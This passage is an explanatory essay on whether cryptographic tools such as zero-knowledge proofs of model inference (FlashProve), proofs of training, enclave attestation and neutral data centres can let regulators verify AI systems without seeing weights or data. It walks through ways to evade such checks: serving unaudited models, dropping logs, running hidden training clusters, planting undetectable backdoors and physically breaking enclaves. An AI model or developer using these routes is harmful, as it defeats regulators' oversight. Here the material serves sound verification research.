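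The tools may also lend respectability to practices that don't deserve it. The lawyer Elizabeth Renieris accepts that they can reduce the risks of legitimate uses of data, but warns that relying on them too much could make privacy "the handmaiden of surveillance and technological overreach" (quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Why PETs (privacy-enhancing technologies) may not always be our friends*, 2021).

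Michael Veale, a law scholar at University College London, shows how this could happen in *Adtech's new clothes might redefine privacy more than they reform profiling*. He discusses a plan by Mozilla and Meta to measure whether advertisements lead to purchases. A user's devices would encrypt records of the advertisements she saw and the money she spent, and send them to two servers. Together, the servers would slightly alter the data and pass on only results about groups of people. Advertisers could then use her browsing history without seeing it. Veale argues that many of the harms come from that use, such as targeting people when they are easiest to persuade. Confidentiality might even encourage more intrusive profiling, based on a user's pulse or eye movements, since a company could say that nobody sees the data.

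Veale thinks that companies gain a new way to avoid responsibility when they can't see the data, because they also can't see the harm. For example, a platform may be unable to stop discriminatory advertising that cryptography hides from it. *When data protection by design and data subject rights clash*, an earlier paper by Veale and two colleagues, describes how some large organisations protect personal data in ways that make it hard for people to see their own records or have them deleted. A capable attacker could still work out whose records they are. An AI company that processed its chatbot's conversations under encryption could likewise tell a regulator that it had no way of knowing whether the chatbot had harmed anyone.

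Rogaway saw the same danger in government. In 2014 Dan Kaufman of DARPA, the US military's research agency, imagined a future in which agencies collect everyone's data in encrypted form. A search for suspects would return only a number, say twelve, and a court and the agency would each have to turn a key to reveal the twelve names. Rogaway called this "utter nonsense", partly because Kaufman's account of who would hold which key made no sense. But he thought such talk, and the funding of the research behind it, gave intelligence agencies political cover for collecting everything. *When PETs misbehave* (Balsa and Shvartzshnaider, 2023) traces the risk partly to a narrow idea of privacy as confidentiality, which the tools may build in. According to *You Still See Me* (2024), AI developers can use privacy-preserving methods to fit within exemptions in data protection law, and then deploy the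 finished system to watch the people whose data those methods had hidden.

Trask and colleagues concede much of this. They call their tools "morally agnostic" and say that whenever a flow of information is called ideal, one must ask "ideal for whom?" Their paper is about means, and the criticisms from Renieris and Veale are mostly about ends, so they could both be right. But Rogaway thinks the choice of means already favours someone. In differential privacy, for instance, he sees the owner of a database as the good guy and the people who query it as the adversary. Ilya Mironov, an expert in the field, told him that these roles are abstract, since a company can treat its own analysts as the adversary, and in one version of the method everyone keeps their own data. Rogaway replied that efficiency, habit and the authorities' wish to hold the data would almost always lead to a central database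 anyway.

In AI oversight, the same model would make the developer the good guy and the regulator the adversary. But the balance of power is different, because in Veale's example large companies study people who can hardly refuse, while in an audit the public's representatives study a large company. The Royal Society's *Privacy Enhancing Technologies* lists greater accountability through audit among the uses of these tools. The tools might also help politically, because a law that compels audits would be easier to defend if the audits exposed no trade secrets. But in that case the oversight would come mostly from the law, and someone has to have the power to pass it.

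### Why the arguments stand or fall separately

The three arguments challenge different parts of the optimists' case. If trust only moves to a worse place, an apparent advance of the oversight-secrecy frontier fails the test because it relies on more demanding assumptions than before. If the answer to a question is itself the secret, the frontier can't move for that question. If secrecy was never the obstacle, the frontier may move a long way without changing the company's position well inside it.

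In Google's test of Gemini with AVERI, only the argument about trust applied. Google had agreed to the test and was willing to let AVERI learn the score, but AVERI still had to trust Google. A proof that rests on mathematics alone, and that each side can check on its own computer, would remove most of the worry about trust, but it would make a state with a forbidden training run to hide no more willing to answer. A company might also refuse a harmless question, even with a perfect proof on offer, because it didn't want regulators to get used to asking.

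A dispute over encrypted messages has the same structure. Some cryptographers are designing protocols that would give governments access to encrypted data without weakening everyone else's security. In *Security Is Not Enough*, Monteiro (2026) argues that people who think of privacy only as security have little to say about such protocols, whether or not the cryptographers succeed.

Although the arguments are independent, fixing one problem can make another worse. For example, narrowing a question limits what the answer reveals but gives more influence to whoever words the question. A chip company that publishes its designs to earn trust gives up its own secrets.

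### The questions in dispute

Optimists and sceptics agree on more than their slogans suggest. Trask and colleagues don't believe that technology can work alone, and Renieris and Rogaway don't believe that it is useless. They differ on six questions, most of which evidence can help to answer:

- What can a prover establish about an AI system without showing its weights, data or code? A proof about declared data, for instance, may say nothing about data that the prover left out.
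- Whom must each side still trust, and would a bribe, a court order or a hidden flaw be easier to arrange than under ordinary inspection?
- How much does a truthful answer give away, both alone and in combination with other answers and with what the verifier already knows?
- Have these technologies persuaded owners to share what they would otherwise have withheld? A successful project is weak evidence if a non-disclosure agreement would have done as well.
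- Do people believe a proof that they can't follow? Schneier thinks that no explanation of a hash function will reassure someone who could lose their life savings by forgetting a key.
- Why do developers and states refuse access? If they open up once their secrets are safe, the optimists have found the right problem. If they then produce new objections, the remedy lies mainly in law and bargaining power.

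## What can be proved without seeing weights, data or code

Zero-knowledge proofs are the optimists' best evidence because they require neither a trusted chip nor a trusted inspector. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical use. A provider can save money by secretly answering with a smaller model than the customer paid for, and a proof would expose the switch without revealing the model's parameters. For years such proofs were too slow for large models. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a free prototype that can generate proofs for answers from a model with 400 billion parameters. An auditor could now realistically ask for such proofs, but they settle only some of an overseer's questions.

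### A proof in four steps

Suppose a developer has a model with two secret weights, 3 and 5. The model multiplies each weight by an input number, adds the products, divides the sum by 8 and drops the remainder. If a user enters 2 and 4, the sum is 26 and the model returns 3.

The developer first commits to the weights by publishing their fingerprint, once, before anyone asks the model anything.

Next, the developer writes the computation as a set of equations, which cryptographers call arithmetic constraints. With *v* and *w* for the weights, *q* for the output and *r* for the remainder, the main equation is

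2*v* + 4*w* = 8*q* + *r*.

The remainder must also lie between 0 and 7. An equation can't state a range directly, so the developer writes *r* in binary, as *r* = *a* + 2*b* + 4*c*, and adds the equations *a*(*a* − 1) = 0, *b*(*b* − 1) = 0 and *c*(*c* − 1) = 0, which hold only if each digit is 0 or 1. The true values are *v* = 3, *w* = 5, *q* = 3 and *r* = 2. If the developer claimed an output of 4, *r* would have to be −6, which three binary digits can't give. Further equations tie *v* and *w* to the fingerprint, so the developer can't invent other weights that would make 4 correct. A language model needs vastly more equations, but they check its multiplications, roundings and other operations in the same way.

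In the third step, the developer generates the proof. Sending the user all the values would reveal the weights, and for a real model the file would be enormous. Two ideas allow a shorter proof that reveals less.

One method merges all the equations into one. It moves everything in each equation to the left-hand side, so that an honest developer gets zero every time. It then combines the results, *c*₁, *c*₂, *c*₃ and so on, using a random number ρ to compute *c*₁ + *c*₂ρ + *c*₃ρ² + … modulo a large prime. If every equation holds, the total is zero whatever ρ is. If even one fails, the total is a non-zero polynomial in ρ, and a non-zero polynomial of degree *d* equals zero for at most *d* values of ρ. With a million equations and 2¹²⁸ possible values of ρ, a false claim would get through less than once in 10³² attempts.

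The other idea lets the user check that total without seeing the values behind it. The developer encodes the values as a much longer list, in which changing one value changes a large share of the entries, and commits to that list. The user asks to see a few entries chosen at random. If a false claim makes half the entries wrong, the chance that a hundred random checks all miss them is 1/2¹⁰⁰. The developer also mixes random numbers into the list, so the few entries the user sees reveal nothing about the weights.

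In practice, the random choices come from a hash of the developer's commitments, so the developer can't know them before committing, and the whole proof fits in a single file. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) describes FlashProve as one of these hash-based proof systems, which Anthropic expects to withstand quantum computers.

In the last step, the user's computer recomputes the hashes and checks the opened entries against the fingerprint, the input and the output, without running the model.

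If the check succeeds, the user knows that the weights behind this fingerprint, run through the agreed equations on this input, give this output. The output may reveal something about the weights, as any output can. But the user doesn't learn who trained the weights, what output another input would give, or when and where the computation took place.

### FlashProve

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick. Meta has published that model's weights, so there were no secrets to protect, as in the GPT-2 trial, but this model was of a realistic size. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the main figures. On a single H100, a graphics processor (GPU) for data centres, the system proves about 110 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 MB, and an ordinary processor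 checks it in about 17 seconds. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests.

The speed depends on handling many requests together. According to *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), a Chinese account of the technical report, a single proof takes about 58 seconds, while a batch of 24 takes about 223 seconds, because the requests in a batch share part of the work of checking the weights.

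The only earlier proof of the same model, by an open-source system called VerInf, took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. It filled 93.6 GB and took another 17.7 hours to check. VerInf ran on a DGX Spark, a desktop machine much weaker than an H100, and the two tasks differed somewhat, so the proving times exaggerate the progress. But the proof size also fell by a factor of about 5,000, which a faster machine doesn't explain.

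FlashProve also benefits from the model's design. Maverick is a mixture of experts. Many of its layers contain 128 alternative blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only one of them, plus a block that all tokens share. A token therefore uses about 17 billion of the 400 billion parameters. FlashProve proves only the work that took place. It also proves that the model picked the right expert, without revealing which one. A model of the same size that used every parameter for every token would presumably need more than twenty times as much work.

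Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that proving which model produced an answer takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. The lower figure comes from a comparison with the time a model takes to read its prompt. Reading usually takes less GPU time per token than writing, so the ratio for long replies may be somewhat lower.

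The technical report also limits the requests that a proof can cover to at most 1,024 tokens, or perhaps 750 English words. That is enough for a short question, but far too little for a model that works through a large program or browses the web for an hour. The limit is probably temporary. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes a system with a window of about 16,000 tokens, which the start-up Attestable announced in August 2026.

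A deeper difficulty is that graphics processors round after almost every operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But 4 + 4 is 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A processor may change the order from one run to the next, whereas a proof needs equations that hold exactly. The FlashProve team therefore took a compressed version of Maverick, with four bits per weight, and converted it to whole-number arithmetic. A provider that serves the usual version will sometimes give an honest answer that the whole-number version would not have given, and it cannot prove that answer. A missing proof is therefore good evidence of cheating only if the provider serves exactly the version it committed to.

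In the main test, each proof covered only the first output token and showed that the committed model gave it the highest score. A separate test covered every token of the reply and did not take measurably longer. However, chatbots often choose at random among several likely tokens, so a proof of an ordinary conversation would also have to show that the random numbers were fair. A provider that could choose them would have some control over the reply.

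Claude, Anthropic's own model, helped to build the FlashProve software. Because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team wrote the main security guarantees in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs that a computer checks step by step. According to Pogorelec, this still leaves three versions of the system (the paper, the Lean protocol and the code that runs), and the team doesn't promise that they match. One of the two checking programs is written in Lean and provably accepts only what the theorem covers. The faster one gave the same result on every test proof. The program that generates proofs has no such assurance. A mistake in it could leak the weights and harm the developer, while a mistake in a checking program could harm the user by letting a false claim through.

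FlashProve comes close to passing the test of moving the frontier on the question of which weights produced an answer. The verifier can establish something it could not establish before, the weights stay hidden, and both sides rely on hash functions and on code that they can read. But the proof reveals the model's architecture, meaning the number, size and arrangement of its layers. Baker and colleagues observed in 2025 that proofs of this type did not hide the architecture, and 孙 confirms that FlashProve doesn't either. In theory, a developer could hide it by treating it as another secret input to a general-purpose set of equations, but those would take longer to prove. For Maverick, the exposure revealed nothing new because Meta had already published the design. A company that keeps its architecture secret would have to reveal it to everyone who checks a proof.

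Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy the system. *AViD Workshop 2026* points out that developers do have a selfish reason to want something like it, because proofs would help them notice if an insider had tampered with a model in service. It also mentions secure enclaves, which are far cheaper, as another route.

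### One benchmark or all traffic

Whether a slowdown of 70 to 95 times matters depends on how much an overseer wants proved. At 110 tokens per second, one H100 would need about 25 hours to prove a model's run on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) totalling ten million tokens. That is very little computing time for a company that owns thousands of these processors.

The 25-hour figure counts question tokens as well as reply tokens. If only reply tokens count towards the ten million, the rate falls to about 39 per second and the job takes about 71 hours. The benchmark must also consist of short items, roughly 9,800 if each fills the window. Their proofs would take up about 183 GB. Checking them one after another would take 46 hours, longer than producing them, but Razzaq reports that one check takes 21 seconds on a single processor thread, so 24 threads working on separate proofs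 might finish in two and a half hours.

A provider that serves its model on 1,000 GPUs would need another 70,000 to 95,000 to prove every answer it gives to every customer, and nobody will pay for that to reassure the users of a chatbot.

A regulator could instead ask for proofs for a random sample of requests. Suppose a provider secretly uses a cheaper model for one request in a hundred. If the regulator picks 300 past requests at random, the probability that it misses every substitution is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. One H100 could produce the 300 proofs in about 50 minutes. The provider must commit to its record of requests and replies before the regulator chooses the sample, because otherwise it could alter the record afterwards. Sampling also works only against frequent cheating. If an attacker alters one reply in a million, a sample of 300 has about a 0.03% chance of including an altered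 reply.

A late proof also doesn't help a user who has already acted on the reply. FlashProve returns the reply first and proves it later on separate hardware, so a user could receive malicious code, run it, and only then learn that it didn't come from the model.

### Proofs of training and of audits

A *proof of training* goes further back than a proof of an answer, which starts from finished weights. It shows that the weights behind one fingerprint came from running a stated training procedure on the data behind another. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) built a system that does this, Kaizen, and describe it in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each based on a batch of examples. Kaizen produces a proof for each step that also checks the previous step's proof, so the last proof covers the whole run. That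 proof is 1.63 MB, and a verifier can check it in 130 milliseconds however long the training lasted.

Generating proofs of training is slow. Kaizen's largest test was an image classifier with 10 million parameters, and each training step, on a batch of 16 images, took 15 minutes to prove. At that speed, a modest run of 10,000 steps would take more than three months. Maverick has 40,000 times as many parameters, and developers train such models on trillions of tokens. The comparison is a little unfair because Kaizen predates FlashProve by two years, and proofs of answers have since become thousands of times faster. But proofs of training would still need to become much faster to cover a frontier model.

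*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, which adds audits to the chain. The developer commits to its data and weights and proves that the weights came from training on that data. An auditor can then name any function of the data or the model, and the developer computes it in private and returns the result with a proof. For example, a photographer could ask whether the training data contained her pictures. The proof of training prevents the developer from removing her pictures before committing to the data, because training on the smaller dataset would have produced different weights.

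Waiwitlikhit and colleagues demonstrated audits for copyright, censorship and how a model would respond to altered inputs, using image classifiers and simple recommendation systems. Their method leaves the model's architecture visible.

Joining all these proofs would let a customer trace a reply to the weights, the weights to the training run, and the run to the data, without seeing any of them. So far, only the first step, from reply to weights, works on a large language model.

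### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof can tie an individual reply to a fingerprint of a model's weights, but it can't show that a company uses only those weights. Suppose an auditor tests a model, receives proofs for all its answers and publishes the fingerprint. A customer can then verify that the audited weights produced a later reply, but only if that reply comes with a proof against the same fingerprint. The provider might still serve the audited model in one country and a different one elsewhere, or keep a more capable model for its own staff.

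The weights are also only part of a product. Most services put hidden instructions in front of the user's message, filter the replies, and let the model search the web or run programs. The same weights can therefore produce cautious behavior in one product and reckless behavior in another. A developer could also commit to its instructions and filters and prove that it applied them, but an auditor can only ask for that proof if they know the instructions and filters exist.

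Proofs about data have a similar weakness. ZkAudit rules out secret additions to one training run if the run started from random weights. If it started from an existing model, as many runs do, the proof does not cover that model's training data, which would need a separate proof. A developer could also have one model read forbidden documents and write new texts based on them, then train a second model on only the new texts. A valid proof would still show that the second model's data did not include the forbidden documents.

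Records of use raise the same problem of completeness. A company asked to prove how often its chatbot gave dangerous advice can leave the worst conversations out of the log before committing to it. Publishing a fingerprint of the log every day would keep it from secretly deleting conversations later, and users could check that the log contained their own conversations. But few users would bother, and a company that was the only user of a model could leave out whatever it liked.

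Proving a test result also doesn't prove that a model is safe, even when the right model was tested and the records are complete. If a model gives no dangerous replies to 1,000 test questions, and those questions are a random sample of what users ask, a standard calculation gives 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below 0.3%. At that rate, a service with a hundred million requests a day could fail 300,000 times a day. People who want dangerous answers also look for questions that produce them, rather than asking at random.

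Anthropic suggests, for example, that before releasing a software change, a company could prove that a certain model spent at least a million tokens looking for a vulnerability in the change and found none. FlashProve could supply such a proof in about two and a half hours, as long as the search consisted of short pieces. The proof would show that the search took place, but a weak model with poor instructions would also find nothing, and its proof would be just as valid. A verifier can read the prompt and look up how good the model is, but would still have to judge whether the search was thorough enough.

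### Claims that something did not happen

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. Under some proposals, companies would have to use their hardware to serve existing models instead of training stronger ones. A regulator could ask a company to prove which answers its models gave over a given period. But as 孙 notes, such proofs show only that the company served those answers, and it may have trained another model at the same time.

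Faster proofs won't remove the difficulty of ruling out secret training runs, because the difficulty is one of logic. A developer can prove that a training run took place by producing that run, but to prove that no other run took place, it must account for every machine that could have carried one out. The proofs won't reveal a machine that the verifier has never heard of. A company could serve customers from one data centre, prove how it computed every answer, and train a forbidden model in another.

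The verifier therefore needs a list of all the relevant hardware and must know how much work each machine can do. Small gaps in the accounts matter. If a company has 10,000 H100s and can explain 97% of their working time over a year, the missing 3% is equivalent to 300 processors running all year. At 400 trillion operations per second each, a plausible rate for training, they would perform nearly 4 × 10²⁴ operations, around twelve times the usual estimate for training GPT-3. Whether such a gap is acceptable depends on the limit in the agreement, because it would hide the training of a small model but not one of the largest.

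Proofs could even make the accounting harder. Proving a computation takes 70 to 95 times as much compute as running it, so a company that had to prove all its traffic would need far more GPUs for proving than for serving. Because those GPUs could also train models, the regulator would have to watch them too.

No proof about a computation can supply the list of hardware, so the verifier has to build it from sales records, inspections, power consumption and intelligence. The network devices that Harack, Trager and colleagues propose would help inside a known data centre but would not help with an unknown one. Once the list exists, the owner can use cryptography to account for what each listed machine did without revealing the details, but this does not cover machines in a building that a state has hidden from inspectors.

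### What sight of the weights would add

Overseers who see everything may still miss a flaw. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the trainer of certain kinds of model can plant a flaw that no efficient test will find, even with access to the weights.

That result concerns a saboteur, but most flaws are accidents. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, explain how an auditor can find much more with access to a model's internals. She can calculate which small changes to a prompt would push the model towards a harmful answer, which is much more efficient than guessing. She can look for signs of a concept in the model's internal activity even when it doesn't appear in the reply. She can also train the model a little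 further to see whether a dangerous ability that seemed absent was only suppressed. Documents, code and data also help, because they suggest where to look.

Proofs can replace some of this access. Goyal and colleagues found access to the internals decisive for catching one trick, reporting the model's response to a different input. A proof of an answer fixes both the input and the output, so it would catch this trick while keeping the weights hidden. In principle, a developer could also prove the result of any calculation on the internals that the auditor specified, as ZkAudit does for small models.

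The hard part is specifying what to prove. An auditor with the weights can run a test, notice something odd and follow it up within minutes. With proofs, she has to write down each question in advance, the developer has to agree to it, and someone has to pay for the computation. Proofs are therefore suitable for confirming a suspicion, but a slow way to form one. A sensible audit might give a few trusted people broad access to look for problems, then use proofs to convince everyone else that the results apply to the deployed model.

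The table assumes that the developer cooperates. Times for FlashProve are for one H100 and short requests.

| Question | What a developer can prove now | Cost | What remains unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did these weights give this answer? | Yes, for a 400-billion-parameter model, up to 1,024 tokens and with the highest-scoring token each time | About 58 seconds for one proof, or 9 seconds each in a batch of 24 | Who trained the weights, and what they do with other inputs |
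| Do customers get the audited model? | Yes, for each reply with a proof against the audited fingerprint | About 50 minutes for a sample of 300 replies | Replies outside the sample, hidden instructions and filters, models in private use |
| Did the model earn this test score? | Yes, if the test consists of short questions and the scoring rule is public | 25 to 71 hours for ten million tokens | Whether the test measures the danger, and how the model behaves outside it |
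| Did the model learn only from the declared data? | Only for small models, as with Kaizen | 15 minutes per training step with 10 million parameters | The origin of the data, and any earlier model that the run started from |
| Do the training data include a certain work? | Only for small image classifiers and recommendation systems, as with ZkAudit | Too high for a frontier model | Altered copies that the agreed comparison fails to recognise |
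| Has the developer trained any other model? | No, though it can prove what known machines did if the computations are small enough | A full list of hardware, plus proofs or other records for each machine | Undeclared machines, and unexplained time on declared ones |
| Is the model safe? | No, only the results of particular tests | Depends on the tests | Failures that nobody thought to test for, and flaws that someone hid on purpose |

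## Who must still be trusted

Users of FlashProve don't have to trust a chip maker or an inspector, but they still rely on hash functions and on the program that checks the proofs. Every other privacy-enhancing technology also requires trust in something, so Schneier is literally right that trust moves elsewhere. But relying on the difficulty of a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades is very different from relying on a stranger's honesty. The prover and the verifier also often face different risks.

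### What each side has to believe

The table compares these technologies with the ordinary alternative, a human inspector who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

| Arrangement | What protects the secret | What makes the answer reliable | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector bound by a confidentiality agreement | Her discretion, the safety of her notes, courts that punish leaks | Her honesty and skill | A second inspection may expose a false report; a leak may never come to light |
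| Secure multiparty computation | Too few participants willing to pool what they hold; correct code; in some protocols, a hard mathematical problem | Participants who follow the protocol, or a protocol that catches those who don't; correct code | None if participants pool their shares in private |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Correct code for generating proofs; in many systems, a hard mathematical problem | A hard mathematical problem, correct code for checking proofs, a correctly written statement | None in the proof itself, since a forgery looks genuine |
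| Homomorphic encryption | A hard mathematical problem; a careful holder of the decryption key | A computer that ran the requested program | None, unless a proof accompanies the result |
| Secure enclave | The manufacturer, its signing keys, whoever has physical custody, the approved code | The same | None in the report, if someone has stolen a key |
| Differential privacy | A data holder who guards the raw records; a small enough ε | A data holder who adds only the stated noise | None in the published figure |

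Every technology in the table depends on honest inputs, so the table does not list them as a separate requirement. None of these technologies would detect by itself that firm C had entered 20 instead of 80. An inspector sometimes can, because she can search places that nobody told her about.

The safest assumptions are those a party can secure for itself. A verifier can write its own program to check a zero-knowledge proof, and a prover can write its own to generate one, so neither depends on the other's software. If a developer and a regulator run a two-party computation, each can also count on itself not to collude. If they hand the work to outside servers, they have to trust those servers not to pool their data. With seven servers and a threshold of four, any four that collude can learn everything, while a smaller group learns nothing.

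The need for a "correctly written statement" is easy to overlook. In the earlier example of a proof, where the correct output was 3, the equations required each binary digit of the remainder to be 0 or 1. If whoever writes the equations forgets that requirement for the digit *a*, a dishonest developer can set *a* to −6 and the other digits to 0, which makes the remainder −6 and allows a false output of 4. The proof is still valid and the cryptography still works, so the only protection is for enough people to read the equations.

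Some proof systems also need a setup, in which someone generates public parameters from a random secret and then destroys the secret. Anyone who kept it could forge proofs. Designers usually invite many people to contribute, so that the setup is safe if even one destroys their part of the secret.

With differential privacy, the data holder often picks ε, which sets the strength of the guarantee. One record can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 22,000 when ε is 10. A company can therefore advertise differential privacy but choose an ε so large that it guarantees almost no protection.

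### From the key in the chip to the report

Enclaves depend on the most assumptions. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes the chain of trust behind an attestation on the H100, the processor used in the GPT-2 trial.

Nvidia gives each chip its own pair of keys in the factory. It burns the private key into fuses inside the chip, keeps the public key, and destroys all other copies of the private key. It also issues a certificate for the public key, so anyone who trusts Nvidia's signature can recognise the chip as genuine.

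When the chip starts, it runs only firmware (its built-in software) that Nvidia has signed. It also generates a second key, the attestation key, and certifies it with the first.

To request a report, a verifier sends the chip a random number of at least 128 bits. The chip takes fingerprints of its firmware and settings, adds the random number, and signs everything with the attestation key. Because the number is new each time, the chip's owner can't reuse a report made before the firmware or settings were changed.

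A checking service, normally Nvidia's own, then confirms that the attestation key belongs to the chip, that the chip's certificate traces back to Nvidia, and that no certificate in the chain has been revoked. It also compares the fingerprints with reference values from Nvidia. The verifier receives a list of results, which according to Nvidia's *GPU Claims* shows whether each certificate is valid, expired or revoked, and whether the revocation information is fresh.

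The report from an Nvidia H100 covers only the graphics processor. The H100 also needs a central processor with its own enclave, such as one from Intel or AMD, and the program that runs the model starts in that enclave. The verifier therefore needs a second report and must trust a second manufacturer.

Nvidia designs the graphics processor, installs its key, certifies the key, signs the firmware, supplies the reference values and usually checks the result. Using Intel's service for the check still requires relying on Nvidia, because the service forwards the evidence about an Nvidia chip to Nvidia and can't verify the machine if Nvidia's service is down. Nvidia also does not support attestation certificates from anyone else for the separate security chips in its systems (Nvidia, 2026). A government that forced Nvidia to certify a false key, or a thief who stole Nvidia's signing keys, could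 produce a report that passed every check on the graphics processor.

Outsiders also have trouble examining the design. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reconstructs it from scattered documents and experiments, and fills the remaining gaps with informed guesses. Harack and colleagues think that any method of examining the whole structure of an advanced chip would destroy it. Inspectors could take apart a small sample of chips, but not the ones in use.

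### Who holds the machine

In 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from current Intel and AMD enclaves. The attack required only cheap, off-the-shelf electronics, according to SC Media. SecurityWeek reported that it also broke the attestation of Nvidia's graphics processors, which depends on those enclaves.

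The manufacturers replied that their enclaves were never meant to withstand such attacks. Intel (2025) repeated that they are out of scope, and AMD (2025) said it did not plan a fix. Nvidia had promised in a 2023 paper to protect against "basic" physical attacks but not "sophisticated" ones, a distinction that is hard to make when the equipment is cheap.

Their position makes sense for cloud computing, which is what they built enclaves for. A bank that rents a server worries about hackers, other customers and perhaps a curious administrator. The cloud company's guards keep strangers out, and the company would ruin itself by attacking its customers. Under a treaty, however, the prover may own the building, employ the guards and have the strongest motive to cheat. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from 2026, points out that the prover can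 also practise in secret on a copy of the equipment.

Custody of the enclave also determines whose secrets are at risk. If the enclave is in the prover's building, a successful attack can reveal the verifier's test questions, and it lets the prover sign a false report that an approved model ran. It reveals nothing new about the prover's model, because the prover already has it. If the enclave is in the verifier's building, the prover's model weights are at risk instead.

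Google owned the cloud in its pilot with AVERI, so a physical attack would have threatened mainly AVERI's questions and the credibility of the score. Google probably had far more to lose from a scandal than to gain from a better score on one small model, but a state determined to evade a treaty may weigh the risks and gains differently. *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that attestations from hardware inside an adversary's data centre are unlikely to be enough on their own against a state. It suggests adding measurements taken outside the chips, such as power consumption, which are cruder but may be harder to fake.

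### A data centre that both sides guard

Harack and colleagues propose running the verifier's tests in a neutral data centre, separate from where the prover works. Computers there would recompute the fingerprints of the data the prover submits, check that they match the prover's earlier commitments, and delete the data after the tests.

Both sides would guard the neutral site, preferably in a country close to neither of them, and nothing would go in or out unless both agreed. Each might keep the right to wipe or destroy the machines if it feared a raid. The data could be encrypted twice, once with each side's key, so that neither side could read it on the way. The same method could keep a newly trained model locked until it passed its tests. That would give the prover a reason to answer awkward questions quickly, but it would also let the verifier withhold a valuable model as leverage.

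Anyone who wanted to tamper with a machine at such a site would have to get past the other side's guards. The prover's own data centre remains a weak point, because hardware there has to produce the commitments. This is one reason Harack and colleagues are interested in special network devices. These devices don't need the most advanced chips, so rival states could manufacture them together in older factories and watch each step.

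The neutral site may prove too hard to secure. Harack and colleagues say that some of its security problems have no publicly known robust solution, and they call its feasibility a major crux for AI verification. They know of no civilian AI data centre that could withstand a serious attack by a capable state, and the neutral site would hold secrets that several states wanted. Their scheme also can't by itself verify a model that uses the internet as it works, as many of today's AI agents do, because data can enter and leave through the connection.

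If the automatic tests couldn't settle a dispute, human assessors could examine the data. They might then have to live apart from most of society for a time so that they don't reveal what they remember.

The 2026 working draft describes a design, not yet built, that is meant to work without any chip both sides must trust. Devices from different suppliers, including each side's own, would repeat the same calculations, and the parties would cross-check the results. A verifier could then rely on its own device to get the answer right, and a prover could rely on its own to stop any other information from getting out.

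### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification rather than a single arrangement that nobody can break. One uses security features inside AI chips, another uses devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and a third uses sensors that measure things like power. The other three depend on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think each layer, in its full form, could verify compliance on its own, so a cheat would have to defeat all six.

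Suppose a verifier used six layers, each with an even chance of missing a violation. If the layers were independent, all six would miss it once in 64 times. But they might share a weakness, such as being unable to detect a secret site that no chip record, employee or spy reveals. If there were a 5% chance of a failure that made every layer miss the violation, it would escape at least 5% of the time, however many layers the verifier added.

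Extra layers also help the verifier more than the prover, because the verifier needs only one layer to work, while the prover's secrets are safe only if none of them leak. If each of the six independently had a 3% chance of leaking something important, the chance of at least one leak would be about 17%. Baker and colleagues accept that verification could expose sensitive information, and want both sides to vet the devices and restrict what they can do. Unless those restrictions work very well, adding layers increases oversight by giving up some secrecy.

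The layers also differ in how soon they could be ready. Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably get around the ones that use chips, network devices and sensors until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblowing and interviews need little new technology, but their value depends on how many accomplices a violator needs, how loyal they are, and how well they lie. The part of the scheme that is most usable now therefore depends on human honesty, which the technology was supposed to make less important.

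### Hard problems and the RSA records

Most cryptography depends on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The RSA cipher, for example, relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the record for factoring RSA challenge numbers was broken twice in 16 days in September 2026. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two factors of the second number, which is 896 bits long, and anyone can check them by multiplying. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Weis used Claude to adapt existing software to graphics processors, and the work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years.

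*Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks these records, attributes them to faster engineering rather than new mathematics. It estimates that breaking a 2,048-bit key, the current standard, would take about 35 billion times as much work as breaking RSA-896. At Weis's speed, that is about a trillion GPU-years. By the same formula, a 1,024-bit key would take about 30 times as much work as RSA-896, or 900 GPU-years, so a thousand GPUs could break one in less than a year. An overseer should no longer accept signatures that depend on 1,024-bit keys.

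The records otherwise change little for the techniques described so far. FlashProve and similar proof systems depend on hash functions. Many systems with shorter proofs depend on a different problem, involving elliptic curves, as does the identity key in an H100. A few proof systems do need a number whose factors nobody knows, so they would have to use a long one. The three firms' method for averaging their salaries doesn't depend on any hard problem.

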